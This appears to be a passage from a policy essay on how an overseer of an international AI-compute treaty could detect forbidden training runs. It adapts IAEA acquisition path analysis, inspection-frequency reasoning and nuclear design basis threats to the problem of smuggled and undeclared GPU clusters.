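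*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes four stages of the agency's work: gathering information about a state's nuclear capabilities, identifying the plausible routes, assessing each step, and estimating how long each route would take. The same time estimates can be made for compute. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about six days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a smuggling network supplying 5,000 chips a quarter would take three months to deliver them. An overseer therefore has far longer to catch the state while it is collecting chips than while it is training. The AI company's route has no such slow step because its chips are already in place, so the overseer would have to watch the company continuously.

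The agency has used similar reasoning to decide how often to inspect. Its criteria have set a goal of detecting the abrupt diversion of the most readily usable material within one month, and within a year for material that needs much more processing. They have also set detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. A declared site of 100 H100s needs about ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so quarterly inspections would give an overseer three chances to catch it. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of success, the overall chance of detection would be about 88%. A site of 10,000 H100s needs only three days, so even monthly inspections would usually come too late.

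Path analysis would also treat states more evenly than a ranking of suspects. The agency applies the same method to every state with the same type of agreement, and the results vary with each state's facilities. A government might accept a finding that its data centres offer five routes to a forbidden run, but it would probably object to being publicly labelled one of the most dangerous evaders. Such objections matter because the treaty's members have to agree to the inspections.

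Inspectors cannot watch every route equally, so they still have to rank them. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept* proposes a method that models a state's capabilities as a network, ranks all the plausible paths through it and then assesses the state's options for cheating or complying. To rank routes this way, an overseer of compute would need to know the limits of each actor's capabilities. The criminal group and the state could both use an unregistered cluster, but only the state's would be large enough to break the treaty's ban. Path analysis would give overseers a better guide to where checks belong, but they would still have to estimate what each actor could do.

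In the 1980s the IAEA used path analysis to develop its inspection criteria, but the criteria listed only the activities inspectors should carry out, without their objectives. The agency later concluded that its staff had come to focus more on completing the list than on achieving those objectives. Compute inspectors could make the same mistake if they counted chips at every declared site while the clusters that mattered were somewhere else.

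### Describing the adversary that checks must stop

Nuclear security uses a third approach, the design basis threat, which is an official description of the adversary that a facility's defences must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has included such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. Operators must defend against the adversaries described "with high assurance".

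The rule, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists attackers' attributes without assigning a tier number. For sabotage, it describes well-trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or die and who know enough to find the equipment they need. They may have inside help, and they may attack as one group or several, through one entrance or many. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) gives governments a step-by-step method for writing and maintaining such descriptions, which cover adversaries' intentions as well as their capabilities.

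A treaty overseer might write: "The adversary has up to 1,000 H100s at as many as ten undeclared sites, $50 million, 30 loyal staff and two years to finish, but no help from a government." A second description could cover a company with 500,000 declared chips and control of all the software on them. Such descriptions would make the overseer's goal specific enough to test. It could pay a team to play the first adversary, with 1,000 real or simulated chips, and see whether its inspectors noticed.

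The description would also force officials to decide who must stop which adversary, a decision that rankings let them postpone. RAND's levels help a developer think about attackers at every grade but do not require it to stop any of them. A design basis threat commits someone to stopping a particular adversary. For a nuclear plant, that is the operator. In compute oversight, the data centre's operator may be the adversary, so the duty would have to fall on the overseer and on others who can see part of the operation, such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

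Any fixed description leaves some adversaries out. Inspectors relying on the first of the two statements above would have no reason to prepare for a government with 5,000 smuggled chips, and an evader who read it would know what to exceed. The figures would also become outdated quickly. If chip performance per dollar continued to grow by 49% a year, $50 million would buy the equivalent of about 1,500 H100s a year later, and the overseer would have to decide whether its checks could still stop an adversary with about 50% more compute. The NRC regularly reviews its descriptions and revises them when the threat changes, and an overseer of compute would probably have to do so every year.
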